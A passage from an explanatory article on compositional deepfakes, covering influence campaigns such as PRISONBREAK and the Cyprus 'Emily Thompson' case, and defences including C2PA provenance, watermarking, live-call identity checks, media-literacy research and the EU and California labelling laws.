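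For days beforehand, the operators had posted fake or misleading videos of unrest, queues at cash machines and people shouting slogans from their homes. They also forged BBC Persian material. One account posted a screenshot of an article about officials fleeing Iran and said the BBC had deleted it within five minutes, which would explain why nobody could find the original. A fake BBC bulletin later included the operators' own fake video of the prison, so the BBC appeared to confirm that the video was real.

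Fittarelli and colleagues think the most likely operator was an Israeli government agency or a contractor working closely with one, but they could not prove it. They argue partly that the timing suggests advance knowledge of the strike. But the first video appeared 48 minutes after the bombing began, and they accept that a professional team could conceivably have made the material without warning. If the operators knew in advance, they combined fakes with an event their own side had planned, which would be very close to what Horvitz described.

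Neither campaign had all five features, and neither investigation showed that the operators tested a story on an audience and rewrote it in response. But both campaigns went well beyond the single fakes of 2022. It is therefore a little surprising that Young and colleagues, including Horvitz, wrote in a short list of expected trends in their January 2026 study that compositional deepfakes "will surface". Horvitz may have been waiting for a more complete example, but PRISONBREAK already looks like an early compositional deepfake by his broad definition.

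### Whether a false history changes beliefs

Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist who studies conspiracy theories, doubts that more people will believe fakes as the fakes get better. He told The Atlantic that people accept a false history if it fits what they already think, matches their politics or comes from a source they trust. People had made similar predictions about the internet, but he had found no evidence that belief in conspiracy theories rose with the use of social media, or even during the pandemic.

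Alice Marwick, a media researcher, objected to the emphasis on technology. She argued that worrying about a deepfake that makes a terrible accusation against a politician distracts from why the accusation would resonate with anyone.

Horvitz replied that propagandists used to rely on intuition, whereas AI would let them test and improve a story quickly, "with more surgical precision on manipulating minds". He also pointed to the quality of the fakes and how easy it would be to make several and place them along a timeline.

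Uscinski's account of belief does not rule this out. AGE would take an audience's existing views into account, so it would look for the lies that Uscinski expects people to accept. It could do less about a lack of trust, because in the simulator's formula someone with no trust in a source does not change their mind, however persuasive the post. A story that fits existing beliefs may also mostly reach people who already hold them, though that could still matter if the aim is to make them act.

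The Atlantic also reported in 2023 that deepfakes offered surprisingly little advantage over simpler methods, such as putting a false caption on real footage. Fakes have improved since then. The later campaigns provide only indirect evidence, because investigators can count views but usually cannot tell whether anyone changed their mind.

A second PRISONBREAK video about the prison received 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes, but almost nobody outside the network responded to its other calls to free the prisoners. The campaign failed to bring a crowd to Evin. Iranians may still have believed the first video, since anyone who did had a good reason to stay away from a building under attack. The first video deceived journalists, at least briefly.

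A case in Cyprus had much larger consequences, although the main evidence was apparently not faked. In January 2026 an X account under the name "Emily Thompson" released secretly recorded footage in which associates of the Cypriot president appeared to discuss undisclosed campaign money. Thompson was a fictional analyst. MedDMO's *The #videogate incident* (2026) reports that dozens of opinion articles had appeared under her name over several years and that her profile picture was probably AI-generated.

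Fact-checkers found no sign of AI manipulation in the scenes with the Cypriot officials, although someone had edited the footage and distorted other voices. The director of the president's office resigned. A Cypriot newspaper later reported that Black Cube, an Israeli private intelligence company, was behind the operation, and the company said it was proud to have uncovered alleged corruption.

This was not a compositional deepfake, because the footage seems genuine and the allegations remain under investigation. But the operators did set up a false source in advance, which may be more useful than planting false evidence. If Uscinski is right that people judge a story largely by who tells it, a propagandist may gain more from spending years building up a persona like Emily Thompson than from making a better video.

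## Defences: provenance, identity checks, media literacy and law

Horvitz's essay ends with eight proposals, some of them too general to assess. He wanted more support for journalism and protection for citizens who film events, because several people's recordings of the same event can confirm one another. He wanted researchers to watch known propagandists for signs of a compositional campaign, such as obscure uploads that later disappear. Software like AGE might help them predict false stories and warn the public in advance. He also wanted experts to attack every proposed defence before anyone relied on it, a practice called red-teaming. He hoped that laboratories would keep their most powerful tools away from malicious users, though free face-swapping programs had already made this difficult.

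More evidence exists on the technical methods for tracing media, checks on live callers, media literacy and law.

### How provenance works for a news photograph

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a damaged bridge with a camera that supports the C2PA standard.

1. The camera computes a hash of the picture, a short code that changes completely if even one pixel changes.
2. It writes a manifest, which contains the hash and statements such as the time and the camera model.
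3. It signs the manifest with a secret key. A certificate links the signature to the camera's manufacturer.
4. A reader's software checks that the signature fits the manifest and that the certificate comes from a trusted list. It then computes the hash of the picture again and compares it with the one in the manifest.

If someone removes a person from the picture with an ordinary editing program, the hashes no longer match and the check fails. An editing program that supports C2PA would instead record the change and sign a new manifest, so the reader could see both the camera's record and the newspaper's edits.

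Most genuine pictures have never had a manifest. Others lose theirs, because a screenshot does not carry it over and some social media sites remove it when a user uploads the picture. A missing manifest is therefore not evidence of a fake.

A valid C2PA manifest proves who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that a picture's caption is true. For example, a bridge in a photo captioned as bomb damage may have collapsed from neglect. This limitation matters a great deal for compositional deepfakes, because they can include staged events. The Russian operation Storm-1516 often used performers, and a C2PA camera would have correctly certified their scenes as camera footage.

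Horvitz also suggested registering media in public ledgers, such as blockchains, so that nobody could later give a new file an old date. This would expose backdated fakes but not those planted in advance, because their early dates are genuine.

### Recovering a lost manifest

An invisible watermark can reconnect a picture with its manifest. Software encodes an identification number in tiny changes to the pixels, and the signer keeps a copy of the manifest in a database under the same number. If a website strips the manifest, a decoder can read the number from the pixels and retrieve the copy.

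The software still has to compare hashes. If they match, the picture is exactly the one the signer certified. If they don't, it is probably an altered version of the certified picture. The alteration may be harmless. For example, when a website compresses the picture, the watermark can survive, but the hashes will no longer match.

Fingerprinting doesn't require any change to the picture. One method divides the picture into squares and computes a short code from their overall appearance, so that slightly altered copies get the same or a similar code. Software searches a database for that code. But two different pictures can share a code, and an edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its code much. A person should therefore check important matches, which makes the method expensive at scale.

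### The 2026 Microsoft study

In the Microsoft study, Young, Horvitz and colleagues worked out what a checking tool could conclude if a company used all three methods. They assumed the company had generated and signed the media on its own secure servers.

A manifest check has three possible results: the hashes match, they don't match, or there is no manifest. The watermark and fingerprint checks have five each, including a failed connection to the database. The researchers identified 60 combinations that attacks or errors could produce. Only 20 gave high confidence, and these come down to two situations:

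- The file has a valid manifest, and the hashes match.
- The file has lost its manifest, but its watermark leads to a stored one, and the hashes match.

Young and colleagues counted kinds of result, not files, so 20 out of 60 isn't a success rate. They expect most files to have no usable record until C2PA is more common, and they describe the list as illustrative, not exhaustive.

Fingerprints alone never produced high confidence. If the manifest is missing, and the fingerprint leads to a manifest with the right hash but the watermark leads to one with a different hash, the study classes this as only a "possible match" because the two methods disagree.

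Young and colleagues recommend showing the public only high-confidence results and leaving the rest to forensic experts. This would prevent some false certainty, but the public would see no result for most media. As people get used to seeing provenance, they may also start to distrust anything without it, including a bystander's genuine video of a crime.

According to the study, sophisticated attackers, such as nation states, are likely to be able to defeat all three methods even when companies implement them well. Many propagandists won't need to defeat them, because they can use open-source generators that add no marks. Provenance is therefore more useful for showing that a news organisation's picture is real than for catching a government's fakes.

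### Reversal attacks

A "reversal" attack uses the authentication system itself to make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real.

In the study's example of the first kind, an attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a real photograph. The tool accurately records that it edited the picture. A crude checker then labels the whole photograph as AI-generated or AI-modified, and people dismiss it. A better checker would show the original and mark the edited area, so viewers could see how little had changed.

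In the opposite attack, someone removes the marks from an AI-generated picture and adds a manifest that falsely labels it as a camera photo. The attacker needs a signing certificate that checkers trust, perhaps a stolen one. C2PA can remove a stolen certificate from its trusted list, but only after someone reports the theft.

A simpler attack changes the date in ordinary photo metadata, which is unsigned. This can make an old disaster look current or a current event look old. Young and colleagues want checkers to ignore such metadata.

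Manifests are harder to trust when cameras and computers sign files offline. The owner of a PC, for example, can alter almost any program on it, including the one that writes the manifest. Security hardware can stop someone from copying the signing key, but it is much less able to stop an unauthorized program from using it. A manifest with a valid signature can therefore contain false statements.

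The study concludes that such devices need a secure enclave, an isolated part of the hardware that protects the signing process even from the owner. This is easiest on phones, which can already detect some kinds of tampering, and hardest on PCs. Since version 2.3, the C2PA standard has allowed certificates to record how secure the signing device is, but in January 2026 there was still no guidance on how to show this to viewers.

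Horvitz hoped for "glass-to-glass" certification, covering media from the light that enters the camera lens to the light that leaves the viewer's screen. Secure hardware would bring that closer, but even a perfectly secure camera can film a screen that is playing a fake.

### The liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can dismiss real evidence as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. Horvitz wanted media education to cover it and noted that people had already exploited the public's knowledge that photographs are easy to doctor.

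In an Atlantic article in January 2026, Mahsa Alimardani described how Iran's government benefited from such doubts during the protests. She argued that AI manipulation, and even the suspicion of it, helped those with the most to hide. Young and colleagues cite her article as an example of people using the results of AI-detection tools to dismiss authentic content. Even an accurate result can be used this way, because some phones retouch pictures with AI without notifying their owners.

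Experiments suggest that such denials can work, depending on the evidence. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno (2024) showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. False claims of misinformation raised support for a politician when people had read about the scandal, but made little difference when they had seen it on video. The video result is reassuring only if people still trust video as much as they did during the study.

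According to Young and colleagues, a digital signature on the original file is the only trustworthy protection against a claim that real media is fake. Protesters are among the people least able to rely on it, because they may have old phones and no internet connection, and a signature that identifies them could put them in danger. Horvitz anticipated this danger and wanted watermarks to allow anonymous publication.

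### Checks for live calls

Horvitz proposed using "authenticity challenges" in live calls to test whether a participant has knowledge or skills that an impostor would lack. Bloomberg reported that a Ferrari executive improvised one in July 2024 during a call from someone imitating the voice of the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

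A good identity-check question has an answer that isn't online or in a stolen email account. People also have to be willing to ask it, and a junior employee may hesitate to test a superior. If a company checked everyone automatically, no employee would have to show suspicion of a superior.

Multifactor authentication is one such check, requiring each person to provide two different kinds of proof before joining a meeting. These might be a password and approval from a registered phone, neither of which a synthetic face or voice can provide. Beyond Identity, a security company, sells a product for Teams and Zoom that checks participants' identities and devices. Such systems work best inside one company and help less when the call comes from an outsider or the attacker hosts the meeting.

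Other products check the call itself for signs of a deepfake. One of them, Pindrop's Pulse for Meetings, is already on sale, according to Biometric Update (*Pindrop makes Pulse for Meetings deepfake detection tool generally available*).

Microsoft planned to add deepfake warnings to Teams in November 2026. Vernet (2026), in *Microsoft Teams : détection des deepfakes en réunion*, explains that certified outside companies would analyse the sound and video, while Teams would only display their warnings. Accuracy could therefore vary between suppliers.

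Microsoft first planned a general release between late November and mid-December, but soon changed the schedule. According to 环球网's *微软Teams将允许第三方工具扫描会议内容，以检测深度伪造内容* (2026), a Chinese report based on Windows Latest, the revised notice listed only a targeted release in mid- to late November. Targeted releases go to customers who have signed up to get new features early. Even if Microsoft had kept to that schedule, most organisations would not have had the warnings by the end of November.

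False alarms could be an even bigger problem on live calls than with recorded videos, because live impostors are probably rarer. If one participant in 10,000 were an impostor, a detector that was right 95% of the time would raise more than 500 false alarms for every impostor it caught. A less sensitive detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more impostors.

*That Teams caller claiming to be IT could soon trigger an AI scam warning* (Endicott, 2026) reports that Microsoft is also working on a Teams feature that will analyse calls and warn users of signs that an unfamiliar caller is manipulating them. Because the warning doesn't depend on spotting a synthetic voice, it could catch a human scammer as well as a deepfake. Participants can also report suspicious people through an option that Microsoft planned to release to all Teams customers in October.

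### Media literacy

On media literacy, Horvitz cited a 2022 study of "inoculation", which shows people how manipulation works before they encounter it. Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues made five short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and emotionally manipulative language. In six randomised experiments with 6,464 people, the videos helped viewers recognise the techniques and tell trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones.

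The researchers also ran the videos as YouTube advertisements in a field study with 22,632 people. Viewers who answered a test question within a day were about 5% better at recognising the techniques. The effect is small, but a short advertisement can reach millions of people cheaply.

In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025), Rakoen Maertens and colleagues tested how long such effects last. Across five experiments with 11,759 people, the effects of text and video lessons could last for a month, while those of games seemed to fade faster. Refreshing people's memory of the lesson helped prolong the effects.

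These lessons would help most against propaganda that relies on crude rhetoric. A compositional deepfake could avoid scapegoating and emotional language and present a calm, consistent series of false documents. The lessons also would not help an employee recognise a cloned voice. Education about deepfakes also has to avoid making people doubt everything, because that would increase the liar's dividend.

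### C2PA in use

By January 2026, several devices on sale had C2PA built in, including Google's Pixel 10 phone and cameras from Leica, Nikon and Canon. In 2025, C2PA launched a certification programme that tests products and maintains the list of trusted certificates.

Viewers benefit only if the websites they use keep the manifests and display them clearly. Young and colleagues found that platforms displayed provenance in very different ways, which makes it hard for people to learn what the symbols mean. They want C2PA to develop a consistent design based on research with users. They also want platforms to let people download the full manifest, even if a social media feed only has room for a small icon.

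### Labelling laws

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act require companies to mark AI-generated media. The table lists the main duties and start dates as they stood in January 2026. By then, the European Commission had proposed giving companies until February 2027 to meet the EU's marking rule for AI systems already on the market.

| Start | Who has to act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
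| August 2026 | EU: providers of generative AI | Mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them, as far as technically feasible |
| August 2026 | EU: users of AI who make deepfakes | Disclose that the content is artificial, with some exceptions |
| August 2026 | California: providers of generative AI | Offer a visible label, embed a hidden one and give the public a tool to check for them |
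| January 2027 | California: large online platforms | Detect provenance data, keep it where feasible and show it to users |
| January 2027 | California: sites that host generative AI systems | Not knowingly offer systems that leave out the required labels |
| January 2028 | California: makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Let users add provenance data to what they record |

EU fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. California's rule for platforms may have the greatest effect on provenance, because it should stop large sites from discarding manifests.

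Young and colleagues criticise California for requiring labels that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Novices can already remove visible labels, and sophisticated attackers can remove the best invisible watermarks. The requirement applies only "to the extent technically feasible", which leaves companies and courts to decide how much is feasible.

The study also warns that California's rule could lead platforms to display ordinary photo metadata, which anyone can edit, alongside signed manifests. And people may trust a visible label without checking the more reliable signed record.

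Microsoft has to comply with these laws, so it has an interest in less demanding ones. But outside research also supports the criticism of permanent labels. Researchers have removed invisible watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of image or sound quality.
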